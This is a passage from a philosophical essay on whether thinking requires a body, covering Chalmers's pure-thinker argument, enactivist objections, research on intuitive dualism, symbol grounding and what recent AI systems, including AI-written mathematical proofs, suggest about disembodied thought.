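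The floating man also has senses. Chalmers notes that the man could see and touch if his circumstances allowed it, and that he may still feel his body from the inside. Gallagher (2023), in *Minimal self-consciousness and the flying man argument*, explains why this inner feeling is hard to remove. People who keep still and cannot see their limbs gradually lose the sense of where their limbs are. But they continue to feel their heartbeat, breathing and hunger, and experiments on sensory deprivation suggest that these feelings grow stronger when the other senses receive little input. Such feelings may contribute to the man's sense of existing, so Avicenna may have failed to exclude bodily awareness as he intended.

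Gallagher therefore imagines a "super flying man" with no inner or outer sensations, and asks whether he would still be aware of himself. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's view implies that he would not, because Humphrey thinks the sense of self depends entirely on sensory experience. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that being conscious of anything includes being aware that one is conscious, which implies that the man would be aware of himself if he were conscious at all.

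Gallagher (2024), in *Phenomenology and interoception*, also doubts that the man's mind would survive the change intact. People with disturbed inner sensation often feel detached from themselves, and the man might have the illusion of a phantom body, as some people born without a limb feel a phantom limb. These are good reasons to doubt that a human being could lose all sensation and still think as before, but they count much less against a thinker that never had a human nervous system.

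### An arithmetician that has never sensed anything

Chalmers defines a pure thinker as a being, which need not be human, that can think but has never had the capacity to sense and has no mental imagery. The imagery condition deals with a kind of case that the philosopher Peter Unger described. Suppose a being comes into existence exactly like a woman who has lost all her senses. It has never sensed anything, but perhaps it can think, since she can. Someone who believes that thought rests on the senses could accept this and say that the being thinks with mental images like hers, which a pure thinker lacks.

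Chalmers counts a capacity as a sense if it brings in information from outside, produces sensory experience, or represents things in a picture-like way. This broad definition makes his task harder, since a pure thinker must lack all three. Because he also counts the bodily senses, the argument applies to theories that ground all thought in the body. He says it works just as well against theories that ground thought in action if we replace "the capacity to sense" with "the capacity to sense and move".

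It has four steps:

1. We can conceive of a pure thinker that thinks only about arithmetic.
2. What we can conceive of is possible, unless something defeats either the claim that we can conceive of it or the inference to its being possible.
3. Nothing we know of does so in this case.
4. So a pure thinker is possible.

The thinker might begin by judging that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's proof supposes that there are only finitely many. Multiplying them all together and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them. That number must therefore have a prime factor that is not among them, which contradicts the supposition. A human being might picture the numbers in a row while following the proof, but no step seems to require a picture, let alone a body. Chalmers is more cautious about geometry, which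 may involve spatial thinking.

In Robert Sawyer's novel *Wake*, an AI system gradually "wakes up" and starts to think without any senses. The system may hear voices in its head, which would count as imagery, but we can easily change the story to remove them.

### From no senses to no body

A being could lack senses and still have a body. If Chalmers is right, something could think without ever having been able to sense. To refute the general claim that all thinking needs a body, we need to show that something could think without having a body. The first possibility implies the second if nothing could have a body without having been able to sense at some point.

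Whether a thinker without senses could have a body depends on the definition of a body. Clark defines a body by its role in sensing and acting, and Thompson and Cosmelli require it to control how its movements and sensations affect each other. A pure thinker would have no body by either definition, even if it consisted of several tonnes of computer hardware. But if a body is any physical system whose cells produce themselves, then a cluster of brain cells in a dish has a body but no senses. If the cluster could do arithmetic, it would be a pure thinker with a body.

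The argument in Turner (2020), *The Cognitive Phenomenology Argument for Disembodied AI Consciousness*, starts from the idea that thinking has a feel of its own. Someone can think that buses are yellow while picturing a yellow bus, or while saying the words silently. Some philosophers hold that these two experiences share a feel that comes from neither the picture nor the words. Turner argues that if this feel can occur without any sensory experience, then consciousness doesn't require sensory processing, and a conscious AI, if one is possible, would not need a body.

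Turner's evidence includes reports of deep meditation in which all sensation seems to disappear. But a meditator's brain still receives signals from her heart and lungs, and her consciousness may depend on those signals even if she doesn't notice them. So the reports don't show that consciousness can occur without sensory processing.

Turner sees only one feasible way for consciousness to need a body but not senses, which is that only living things are conscious and living things have bodies. Turner rejects this because enactivists who connect consciousness with life generally think it also requires sensing and acting. That gives those enactivists a reason to reject the argument's earlier claim that consciousness doesn't require sensing, but it isn't a reason to think they are wrong. Others who connect consciousness with life don't think it requires senses. Seth, for instance, finds it conceivable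 that lab-grown brain tissue without senses could be conscious.

### What might defeat the argument

Chalmers thinks the most serious challenge to the possibility of a pure thinker, one without senses, is that thinking may have a hidden essence, as water does. If that essence required senses, a pure thinker would only be "schminking", which resembles thinking but lacks its essence.

His main reply is that "thinking" is more like "eye" than like "water". An octopus's eye evolved separately from ours and develops from different tissue, but nobody says that an octopus has only "schmeyes". If a Martian judged, wondered, drew conclusions and corrected its mistakes, it would seem equally odd to deny that it was thinking because its insides were unlike ours. He also says in *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023), the slides for the lecture behind the paper, that schminking "seems good enough"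 for an AI system. This is convincing at least for arithmetic, since Euclid's proof would be no less valid if a schminker worked it out.

The other possible defeaters are theories about what thoughts consist of. Chalmers says the usual arguments support each theory for *some* thoughts, but a theory would have to cover *all* thoughts to rule out a pure thinker.

The theory that concepts are partly sensory is very plausible for the concept of red and much less plausible for the concept of two. Some psychologists and philosophers defend it for all human concepts, but their evidence is about human beings, so it does little to show that nothing else could have concepts with no sensory part.

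Externalists hold that what a person thinks about depends partly on her surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's example, a woman on Earth has an exact double on a planet where a different liquid looks like water. Both think "water is wet", but the woman is thinking about H2O and her double about the other liquid. It is hard to construct a similar story in which the double's thought "two plus two is four" is about something other than two and four. Tyler Burge argued that people can have almost any concept, including two, by relying on what others in their community mean by a word, but this does not show that they can't have the concept in any other way.

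"The Extended Mind," by Clark and Chalmers, argues that a notebook can count as part of its owner's memory because it does for the owner what memory in the head does for other people. The argument assumes that some remembering happens in the head, so it cannot show that all thinking extends into tools.

The remaining theories hold that all thinking consists partly of bodily processes, or partly of motor action. Chalmers cites recent reviews that favour the weaker versions. He says arithmetic may well require mental action, but finds it much less plausible that it requires the capacity for bodily action. Children learn to add on their fingers but can later add without them.

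This reply answers theories about movement, but not the enactivists who connect mind with life, because they never argued from some thinking to all thinking. They claim that *all* cognition is the activity of something whose own existence is at stake, and they base this on what it takes for anything to have meaning. Chalmers says he has not addressed arguments that thought requires biology, so his list of possible defeaters omits the most general argument for a living body.

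### What it could think about

A pure thinker could not think about everything we think about. Chalmers also considers a pure thinker/talker, which can understand and produce language but has no other link with the world. Words would reach it as digital input or by a kind of telepathy, not through eyes or ears. His definition of a sense is broad enough to include the stream of words, so this being is not strictly a pure thinker.

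| Subject | Pure thinker | Pure thinker/talker |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and logic | Yes | Yes |
| Itself and its own thoughts | Yes | Yes |
| Causes, laws, parts and wholes | Yes | Yes |
| Water, or Barack Obama | Only by description | Yes, through other people's words |
| Something it perceives as "this" or "that" | No, except perhaps its own thoughts | Its linguistic input, and perhaps things a speaker has pointed out |
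| Redness, pain, loudness | Only their place in a structure | In part, by relying on other speakers |
| How to ride a bicycle | At most some theory | At most some theory |

The pure thinker could think "I think, therefore I am". It could also think about the world outside it, for example that something causes its thoughts, or that there are quantities related by certain laws. If it could observe its own thoughts, it might develop a small science to explain their patterns.

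Chalmers calls such a being a largely structuralist thinker, because it could understand how things are related without knowing what they are like. He compares it with a person with red-green colour blindness, who can know how red is related to other colours without knowing how it looks. The philosopher Catherine Wilson wrote that the bodiless souls Descartes believed in would be "almost nothing", capable at most of intellectual memory and thought without images. Chalmers agrees that being a pure thinker would not be much fun, but he thinks that mathematics, philosophy and speculative science amount to much more than almost nothing.

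It is less clear whether the thinker could have the concepts of space and time. It could understand space as a mathematical structure, but perhaps not as the space we see and move through. Chalmers's lecture slides include time among the concepts it could have. His published paper says only that the thinker might arrive at the concept by noticing that its thoughts come one after another. Kant's reply to people who doubt the outside world implies that it could not do even this.

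Adding language makes the greatest difference to thoughts about particular things. If someone tells the thinker/talker that Obama was president of the United States and is from Hawaii, it can begin to think about Obama, much as we can think about Aristotle without having met him. The name reaches it through a chain of speakers that began with people who could see and hear Obama, so the thinker/talker relies indirectly on other people's senses.

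We would expect all these limits if the likeness claim is true. A thinker without senses would not have a mind like ours, and much of what it lacked would concern bodies. But these limits would not prevent it from proving Euclid's theorem.

### Does being conceivable make it possible?

Many people who have not seen Euclid's proof could easily suppose that there is a largest prime number, without noticing that the idea contains a contradiction. The idea of a pure thinker might also contain a contradiction that nobody has noticed.

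Chalmers's second step allows for this, since a later discovery could defeat the inference. His argument therefore creates a presumption that pure thinkers are possible and leaves opponents to find something wrong with them. He calls his replies to the possible defeaters "far from conclusive".

Chalmers is better known for a more ambitious argument of the same type, about zombies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a zombie behaves just like one of us but has no conscious experience, and many philosophers think that if zombies are possible, physicalism (the view that everything is physical) is false. A reader can reject that argument and still accept that pure thinkers are possible, because a pure thinker could be made entirely of matter, and so its possibility would not count against physicalism.

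Even if the argument succeeds completely, it shows only that a pure thinker is possible in the widest sense, in which angels may be possible too. A critic of machine minds can accept that and still say that the *laws of nature* prevent anything without a body from thinking. Answering this critic requires some reason to believe that a machine operating under those laws would think, not just a stipulation that an imagined machine does.

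### Do we know what we are imagining?

Thompson and Cosmelli argued that when we work out what a brain in a vat would need, we end up describing a body. This doesn't happen with Sawyer's AI system, though an enactivist might suspect that it would happen with a pure thinker. When we fill in the system's details, we get processors, memory and a power supply. None of these has to sense or move, so they don't make up what Thompson and Cosmelli mean by a body.

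A better objection is that the story includes no account of what makes the machine's activity *thinking*. We simply have to assume that the machine judges that one plus one is two. Since the machine has no inputs or outputs, we need to know how it differs from one whose states change without meaning anything.

Chalmers answers that structural concepts get their content largely from their role in the thinker's reasoning. On this view, a state means "plus" if the thinker reasons with it as we reason with "plus". But one pattern of reasoning can fit several subjects. Adding 3 and 4 to get 7 has the same pattern as multiplying 8 by 16 to get 128, because 2³ × 2⁴ = 2⁷. So if the machine's states fit the addition of whole numbers, they also fit the multiplication of powers of two.

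Richer connections would help. If the machine could count its own thoughts, and its state for "two" occurred when there were two of them, the second interpretation would no longer fit. Some philosophers of mathematics also believe that numbers are only positions in a pattern, which would make the ambiguity harmless. Arithmetic is therefore the subject where internal connections are most likely to be enough. An enactivist will say that even the right pattern means nothing *to the machine* unless the machine has something to lose. But that is the premise of the argument from life, not something we learn by imagining the machine in more detail.

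Shanahan objects to hidden minds for a different reason. However complex an entity's behaviour, he classes it with a brick if we could never understand it or find a way to be with it. A pure thinker has no outward behaviour, so it would seem to belong with the brick too. But suppose engineers attached a printer to the machine and it printed Euclid's proof. It would be natural to say that the machine was already working on the proof before it had a printer.

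Enactivists can also say that the story assumes what it is meant to show, that thinking can be separated from living. Thompson holds that mind "in its most articulated forms belongs to life". Readers can enjoy Lewis Carroll's description of a grin that remains after the cat has vanished without concluding that such a grin could exist. In *The Mind-Body-Body Problem*, Hanna and Thompson (2003) quote the philosopher David Woodruff Smith's remark that Descartes reduced the body to a mechanism, ignoring the difference between a living organism and a material thing. Anyone who starts with that picture can easily leave the body out, because it never seemed to have anything to do with thought.

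This is a fair warning about how easily people imagine such things, but it doesn't show that a pure thinker is impossible. A grin can't exist without a mouth because a grin is a shape that a mouth takes. To rule out the pure thinker in the same way, enactivists would have to say what thinking is and why only a living thing could do it. Otherwise they are assuming that thinking and living are inseparable, just as much as Chalmers is assuming that they are not. Sá Pereira, de Souza Filho and Barcellos (2023) complain that enactivism depends heavily on setting aside the familiar thought experiments that favour dualism, the view that the mind is not physical. Their complaint is fair against any enactivist who claims that only living things could have minds.

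### Why minds without bodies are easy to imagine

Psychologists have studied why people find it natural to think of the mind as separate from the body. In *Are You a Closet Dualist?*, Berent and Sansiveri (2025) showed students words such as "hand" and "belief" with a pair of labels, such as "body" and "object", and asked them to decide quickly whether each word belonged under either label. In the first experiment, 32 students sorted words faster and more accurately when "body" was paired with "object" than with "stuff", a label for things like water and sand. When "mind" replaced "body", the other label made no difference. In later experiments, people found "mind" easier to combine with "airy" than with "solid", even if they said they rejected dualism.

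The psychologist Paul Bloom has proposed as an explanation that, from infancy, people expect an object to move only when something touches it but expect other people to move because of what they want. A hand reaching for a cup doesn't fit the first expectation, so people come to treat minds as exempt from the rules for objects.

Evidence from different cultures is mixed. A 2014 working paper by Chudek and colleagues reports that Fijians with more Western education gave fewer dualist interpretations, which suggests that dualism is not simply a Western import. In *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues asked people in six populations what continues after death. People were more likely to say that knowledge and desires continue than that bodily states do, but most answers were not dualist. *The Embodied God* (Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues, 2019) found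 that Christians' intuitions about persons as physical beings interfere with what they have learned about God. The philosopher Mitch Hodge has pointed out that people around the world picture the dead as having bodies, according to Cognition and Culture's *Are humans intuitive dualists?*. Berent's *How to tell a dualist?* accepts that our sense of self is partly dualist and partly not, and may well be contradictory.

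*The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* suggests that the apparent gap between mind and body may come from how people think and not from how things are. If people do tend to imagine minds without bodies for this reason, they would find such minds easy to imagine whether or not they were possible, so the ease would be very weak evidence that they are. For a similar reason, the billions of thinkers with bodies are weak evidence that all thinking needs a body.

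This weakens Avicenna's argument more than Chalmers's. Avicenna relies on what readers find obvious when they imagine themselves in the void, and a bias could easily make the wrong answer seem obvious. Chalmers also relies partly on intuition, but he then considers the theories that might show it to be wrong. His pure thinker also doesn't have to be immaterial, since it could be a machine in a locked room.

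The bias may even work against him. According to *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*, people think that an exact copy of someone's body would have the person's scar but not her knowledge and beliefs. Anyone who thinks this way would presumably be less inclined to believe that engineers could make a thinker just by building the right physical system. They should find it easy to imagine an angel doing arithmetic, but may find it hard to accept that a computer could.

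## What AI systems show, and which of them lack a body

Chalmers's pure thinker, which has never had senses, is imaginary, so a skeptic can object that he merely stipulated that it thinks. AI systems exist, and we can observe what they do. A critic may argue that they don't think, because whatever thinks has a body and they have none. The arguments so far have concerned the first premise. The second depends on what "body" means, since people use the word in at least four ways, and a machine that lacks a body in one sense may have one in another.

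### Four senses of "body"

In the weakest sense, anything with physical *hardware* has a body. All AI systems have one in this sense, and Shanahan notes that even a language model runs on racks of computers in a data centre. He still calls language models disembodied because they have no *located* body. People and other animals do have one, since each continuously perceives and acts on a lasting world, extended in space, from one limited region of it, alongside others who do the same.

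Clark proposes a *functional* sense, in which a body is whatever does certain jobs for a thinker. A person's decisions first affect the world through her body, which also carries the sense organs she points at things. It lets her shift mental work onto her surroundings, as Ada the accountant does with her pad. Its fixed features, such as the distance between the eyes, also save the brain some calculation. Clark says something could do these jobs without being a single object in ordinary space, so a thinker might have a virtual body, a scattered one, or several bodies.

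A *living* body produces and maintains itself, as a cell does. This is the sense that matters to enactivists who connect mind with life. Thompson and Cosmelli define a body as something that sustains itself and controls its own sensing and moving, which combines parts of the living and functional senses.

| | Hardware | Located body | Functional body | Living body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only language model | Yes | No | Barely | No |
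| Agent that uses software tools | Yes | No | Arguably | No |
| Agent in a simulated world | Yes | Only within the simulation | Yes | No |
| Robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Synthetic cell such as SpudCell | Yes, though not a computer | No | No | Not yet |

Some of these entries are debatable. A text-only model can't point a sensor at anything, because it just receives the next piece of text. But it can write down intermediate steps and read them back, which is a little like using Ada's pad. An agent with software tools can do much more, such as choosing which file or web page to open next, or running a program, seeing an error message and changing the program. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) urge AI researchers to adopt enactive ideas, and they treat it as an open question whether "a software agent with tools and APIs" counts as embodied. (An API is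 a channel through which one program uses another.) Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward.

SpudCell has a definite location, but it doesn't steer itself by what it senses, and it can't yet make all of its own machinery. We can't rank these systems on a single scale from less embodied to more, because a robot has every kind of body except a living one, while a future synthetic cell might have a living body but lack most of the other kinds.

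### What each sense would exclude

A critic who argues that machines can't think because thinking needs a body and machines lack one has to mean the same thing by "body" in both premises. If it means hardware, the general claim is that everything that thinks must be physical. Many philosophers and scientists would accept this, at least as a law of nature. It rules out ghosts and angels but not computers, because every computer is physical.

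Cruz (2025), in *How Does Having a Body Make a Difference?*, sets a slightly stronger requirement, that intelligence needs bounded bodies. Some theorists hold that a mind can extend into notebooks and ships' instruments, and Cruz worries that without some limit the whole universe would become a single computation. Cruz is tempted to define bounded bodies as local low-entropy systems, roughly regions more orderly than their surroundings. Perhaps every thinker does need such a boundary, but a working computer seems to have one, as does a snowflake.

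If "body" means a living body, the claim that all thinking needs a body excludes every computer and robot. Most of the evidence cited for embodiment does not support this version of the claim. Experiments on hands, eyes and the motor cortex might suggest that a thinker needs hands and eyes, but a robot can have both. Excluding robots requires the argument from life, which relies on the disputed premise that nothing can matter to a system unless its own existence is at stake.

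Requiring a body in the located sense excludes a chatbot but not a robot, which leads to an odd result. Suppose a language model in a data centre works out that 91 is 7 times 13. Engineers then connect it to a robot, and it goes through the same steps again. If the model lacked only a located body, it was not thinking the first time but may have been thinking the second time, although the robot's arms and cameras played no part in the arithmetic. A critic could avoid this result by requiring a body that contributes to the thinking, but would then have to say what the body contributes to arithmetic.

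The claim that all thinking needs a body is easy to accept if "body" is meant in a thin sense, but it then excludes almost nothing that engineers could build. The claim excludes a great deal if "body" is meant in a thick sense, but it then needs a much stronger argument. A critic can easily miss this by defending the claim in the thin sense and applying it in the thick one. For example, it is plausible that a thinker must interact with something outside itself, and that whatever interacts has a body of *some* kind, but it doesn't follow that a thinker needs limbs or a metabolism.

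### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the best-known argument that a thinker must have some connection with the world. In 1990 he imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition consists only of more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He argued that solving it requires connecting some symbols to things other than symbols.

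The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this reasoning to language models in 2020. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) retells the story they used. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to impersonate one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fighting off a bear, it can't give any, because it has never had access to the things the words stand for.

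As an argument about bodies, this becomes:

1. Thinking requires symbols that mean something to the thinker.
2. Symbols mean something to a thinker only if at least some of them connect to things that are not symbols.
3. Only perception and action can make that connection.
4. Only something with a body can perceive and act.
5. So only something with a body can think.

This argument is not specific to human beings, so it is broad enough for a critic of machine minds to use. But each of its last three premises is open to question.

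The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill question the second premise. They say that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and that a system can learn those relations from text. Their argument is most convincing for concepts such as *prime number* and *quark*, which nobody learns by looking at examples, and less convincing for *red*.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen question the third. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. A model that learned from the community's writings may refer to the galaxy in the same way. Chalmers relies on the same kind of connection in his example of Obama.

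Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what "body" means. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it has received feedback on its use of the words "file" and "delete". This gives the agent the kind of connection with the world that Harnad asked for, at least for words about computers, without a located body. But the feedback reaches the model mostly as text, and it changes the trained network only if engineers use it for further training. According to van Duijn and colleagues, nobody has yet tested whether acting this way changes how models represent word meanings.

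Bender and Koller also used the octopus story to predict that a system trained only on text would fail to give useful advice about a bear. That prediction has not held up well. Present language models give sensible advice about bears because many people have written about them, whereas the octopus had read only the messages of two islanders. A defender of Bender and Koller can still say that the advice means nothing to the model, but the bear example was supposed to show that a lack of meaning would make the advice fail.

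Some authors generalize from human beings to all thinkers with little argument. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists grounding as a requirement for *any* general intelligence, while acknowledging that human intelligence is the only example we have. Bakshi's reasons include that human concepts grow out of bodily experience and that a witness in court has to share a world with everyone else. These are reasons to think that people and their institutions depend on grounding.

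### Grounding without embodiment

Ma and Narayanan accept that intelligence needs grounding but deny that grounding needs a body. They say a symbol is grounded if it has a consistent, causal connection to something in a reality outside the symbols. They then consider the four abilities that make up intelligence on their definition:

- *Prediction* needs no grounding, since language models predict text from its statistical patterns.
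- *Motivation* does, because an agent with a goal has to rank some situations above others, and patterns among symbols contain no such ranking.
- *Understanding of causes* requires an agent to act and see what changes.
- *Learning from experience* requires feedback about which results were good.

They argue that a digital environment can supply everything on this list. For example, programs have taught themselves to play chess and Go better than any human by playing and finding out whether they won. So an agent could have all four abilities without a body.

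The argument is valid, but both of its main definitions have problems, starting with grounding. When a program plays chess against itself, the board is only a data structure, made of more symbols. If that counts as a reality outside the program's symbols, then almost any program with an environment has grounding. If it doesn't, the chess program learned from experience without grounding, which Ma and Narayanan say is impossible.

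Defining embodiment as presence in physical space would make a server embodied too. Proponents of this definition recognise the problem and reply that the hardware merely implements the computation, since the same program would give the same results on another machine. But a robot's control program could also run on another chip, and nobody would conclude that the robot has no body. If functionalists are right about people, a human mind could also run on different hardware, and we still have bodies. Showing that a program doesn't depend on any *particular* hardware therefore doesn't show that it has no body.

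Their imagined agent, which earns money online by selling code, is better described as lacking a located body and a living one. By Clark's definition it probably does have a body, because it chooses what to look at, acts, observes the results and keeps notes. Clark could therefore accept everything they say about the agent and still hold that intelligence needs a body in his functional sense.

Their definition of an agent also includes sensing and interacting, so an agent in their sense always has some contact with an environment. A pure thinker has none. If Chalmers is right that a pure thinker could still prove that there are infinitely many primes, then thinking doesn't require grounding in their sense, whether or not intelligence does.

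Ma and Narayanan expected embodied systems to become intelligent first, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build. Mathematics and programming may be exceptions, because a computer can often check whether an attempt succeeded.

### Colour and direction

Researchers can also examine what a model has learned from text. Colour is a good test because people have a detailed sense of which colours look alike, and a text-only model receives no visual input.

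Mostafa Abdou and colleagues carried out an early study of this kind in 2021. According to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), they compared how similar a model's internal states were for two colours with how similar the colours are in a standard map of human colour vision. They also fitted a simple formula to predict a colour's position on the map from the model's internal state. Both methods indicated that text-only models had learned some of the map's layout.

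In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick described a small grid to GPT-3 in text and gave it a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north". The model could then use direction words that had not appeared in the examples. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the whole grid, so that every word pointed somewhere new but the directions kept their relations to one another. When they scrambled the directions at random, it failed. This suggests that the model had learned from text how the directions are related and needed the examples only to determine the grid's orientation.

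A newer study of colour, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026), gives a less favourable result. The researchers tested five text-only models and one that also takes images. They used 8,521 plain descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green", and 21,364 more inventive ones in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night". People had written each description to name a particular colour, so the researchers knew where it belonged on the map. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers recorded its internal state at each one.

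To compare the model with the map, they turned the distance d(i, j) between colours i and j into a similarity,

K(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σ²),

which is 1 if the colours coincide and close to 0 if they are far apart. The constant σ sets the scale. They made one table of similarities from the model's internal states and another from the map, adjusted both to a common average and size, and added up the products of matching entries:

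alignment = Σ K_model(i, j) × K_map(i, j).

The result is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern and about 0 if they are unrelated. In samples of 122 plain English descriptions, the text-only models scored between 0.20 and 0.26 at their best layer and between 0.08 and 0.17 at their last. At their best layers, the models scored 0.31 to 0.41 on descriptions with a basic colour word such as "red", but only 0.07 to 0.10 on those without one. The models' layouts for different languages matched each other more closely than they matched human vision, with average scores of 0.56 to 0.71 before the first layer of processing. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learned how people talk about colour more than how colours look.

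That seems right for these models, though they are small by present standards. In three of the five, the best match in the samples of 122 came before any processing, when the model has only looked up each word piece separately. Much of the match may therefore come from individual words. The low scores in the last layers are less revealing, since those layers prepare the model's next word and may drop information no longer needed. The researchers also found that a simple classifier using one model's sixth layer could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 percent accuracy. But many of the descriptions name the colour, so the classifier could score well just by telling the word "red" from the word "blue".

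A critic could reasonably use this study to argue that a text-only model doesn't represent colour as sighted people do, which supports the likeness claim. But it doesn't show that the model can't think about colour. Blind people who have never seen strawberries can still reason about whether two of them will match in colour.

### Maps with impossible streets

A model can perform well without a coherent picture of its subject. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on taxi journeys in Manhattan, and it learned to predict the next turn almost perfectly. But when they reconstructed the street map implied by its predictions, the map was full of streets that couldn't exist, and the model did very badly when it had to take unusual detours.

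The same researchers also tested two models that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The model trained on championship games had an incoherent picture of the game, while the one trained on random games passed the tests for coherence. Neither had a body or had ever touched a board, which counts against the explanation that the taxi model went wrong because it had never driven a taxi. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that the difference lay in how much of the game the data covered. Experts avoid most possible positions, just as taxi drivers avoid most routes.

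Other failures proved less permanent than they looked. In a study that van Duijn and colleagues describe, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. Models that reason step by step do much better, although the likelihood of the answer still affects them. If lacking a body had caused the original failure, writing out the steps should not have helped much.

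### Models that see and act

Leading models now take images as well as text and act through software tools, so they are poor evidence about what can be learned from text alone. They are still evidence about whether thinking needs a located body or a living one, since receiving camera images gives a model neither.

To find out what images contribute, we would ideally compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on images. Chalmers discusses an early comparison of roughly this kind, in which OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without image training on exams such as those for law school. The two versions did about equally well. He thinks we should expect this, because if a powerful text-only model received all the same information in words, images should give it no further advantage on questions in words.

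He adds that the distinction between the two kinds of model is not sharp. Both receive strings of numbers, and a powerful text-only model could process an image file written out as text. He is tentatively inclined to call that a sort of sensing. If that is right, the premise that text-only models have no senses is also in doubt.

Images have not solved the problem of spatial understanding either. Models that combine vision and language have had trouble with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which many such problems remain. O'Regan and Noë might have predicted this, since they think seeing requires practical knowledge of how things change as one moves, and still pictures don't provide it. But captions rarely mention that one thing is to the left of another, so the models may have had too few examples. Training similar models with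 and without control of a moving camera would help distinguish these explanations.

### New theorems

Mathematics seems to need a body less than any other subject, and AI systems have recently produced major results in it. One of these results concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For a table with n rows and n columns, both are built from the same n! products, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Each product multiplies n numbers, with one from each row and one from each column. The permanent adds all of the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the rest.

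The minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant in roughly n³ steps. Since the late 1970s, researchers had suspected that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that they were right. The number of additions and multiplications the permanent requires grows faster than any fixed power of n, a result specialists write as VP ≠ VNP. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

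AI systems have also made progress in geometry, where Chalmers was more cautious. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026), another result concerns spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Human mathematicians can't see or walk round such spaces either, so they also have to reason about them in other ways.

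These results count directly against any claim that this kind of work needs a located or living body. Pothos and Widdows (2025) come close to such a claim in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, where they list embodiment as one of four ingredients, besides language, that are essential to the highest human achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. A defender could say that proving an existing conjecture is a lesser achievement than inventing quantum mechanics, but the new proofs make it harder to believe that embodiment explains the difference.

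### Is it thinking?

Suppose someone says that performance P requires a body, so that everything that does P has one. A single system that does P without a body refutes this. To refute the claim that *thinking* requires a body in the same way, we would also have to know that the system was thinking. That leaves three statements that can't all be true:

1. Everything that thinks has a body.
2. Nothing could prove VP ≠ VNP without thinking.
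3. A system without a body proved it.

If "body" means a located or living one, the third statement is hard to deny. A critic who wants to keep the first must then give up the second. This has some precedent: people once assumed that playing chess well took thought, and many changed their minds when computers began to win.

The critic is right that a proof alone doesn't guarantee that thinking produced it, since a program that printed every possible string of symbols would eventually print the same proof. How a system produces its results therefore matters. In a 2025 study that van Duijn and colleagues describe, researchers at Anthropic looked inside a language model while it wrote rhyming couplets. Candidate rhyme words were active in the model before it began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed one of them, the line changed. At least in this case, the model was working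 towards a word it had represented in advance, which is some evidence of planning, though a couplet is far simpler than a proof.

Still, when a person proves an important new theorem, we take it as excellent evidence that she has been thinking, without first checking whether she used her hands. A critic who gives up the second statement has to explain why similar evidence should count for so much less when it comes from a machine. Answering that the machine has no body would assume what the critic is trying to show.

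### Borrowed bodies

Many critics reply that language models depend on human embodiment indirectly, through the text that people wrote, and Dreyfus's defenders can say the same. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) say that the models get round the symbol grounding problem, rather than solve it, by using content that people have already grounded.

They make this precise by comparing two sets. Let h be a person's situation when she asks a question. P_human(h) contains the propositions that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable human sources, and P_AI(h) contains the propositions that the user finds in the model's answer. The answer is sound if

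P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

meaning that everything in the first set is also in the second. Anything left over is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. On this account, whatever the model gets right is derivative of human experience.

The new proofs are a problem for this account. In early November 2026, no human source reported a proof of VP ≠ VNP or explained how to prove it. If the ideal person can conclude only what the sources more or less state, the AI's proof was a hallucination, which is absurd, because Lean has checked it. If the ideal person can draw *every* logical consequence of the sources, the theorem was already in P_human(h). But then calling the proof derivative barely distinguishes the AI from human mathematicians, who also derive their theorems from what others have written.

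Even if the models' abilities do depend on human bodies, this supports a weaker claim than the one the critic needs. Let Lxy mean "x learned from y". The weaker claim is

□∀x (Tx → (Bx ∨ ∃y (By ∧ Lxy))),

or necessarily, everything that thinks either has a body or learned from something that has one. Language models satisfy this condition. So the claim that they borrowed our embodiment, taken as a claim about where their abilities came from, gives no reason to deny that they think.

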